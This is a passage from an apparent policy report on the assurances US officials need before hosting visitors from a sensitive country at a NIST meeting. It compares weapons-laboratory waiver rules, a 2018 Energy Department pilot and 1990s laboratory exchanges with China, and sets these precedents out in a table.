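Past exchanges give the official some idea of what to put in the file. The U.S. Code sets out the certifications for a waiver at the weapons laboratories. Its notes describe a two-year pilot programme, created in August 2018, under which the Energy Secretary conducted additional background reviews. To admit a visitor from a sensitive country under the pilot, the Secretary had to find that the visit served the national interest and would advance the department's science, and the department had to carry out a security plan for that person. The laboratory exchanges with China in the 1990s also had conditions.

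| Assurance | Where officials have needed it | How the illustrative protocol provides it |
|---|---|---|
| The visit serves the national interest | Weapons laboratory waiver; 2018 pilot | The statement written in March of what the United States hopes to learn |
| Visitors will learn nothing classified | Weapons laboratory waiver | Published slides, and speakers who have not worked on the classified benchmark |
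| Other agencies have advised on the risks | Weapons laboratory waiver; 1990s exchanges | Advice from the FBI and the State Department before 26 May |
| The background review found no unreported military or intelligence ties | Weapons laboratory waiver | Name checks, compared with the CVs that the visitors supplied |
| A security plan covers the visitor | 2018 pilot | The schedule and the rules for the room |
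| Both sides contribute | 1990s exchanges | An equal number of talks from each delegation |

Of these conditions, only the background screening is clearly required for a meeting at NIST. An official who satisfied the others anyway could tell a congressional committee that the visitors had been held to much the same standards as visitors to Los Alamos.

The second assurance, that the visitors will learn nothing classified, is the hardest to give honestly. The official can check what the other five cover before anyone arrives, but this one requires predicting what eight people will say over two days, including at lunch. The official's best grounds for giving it are the names on the American list.
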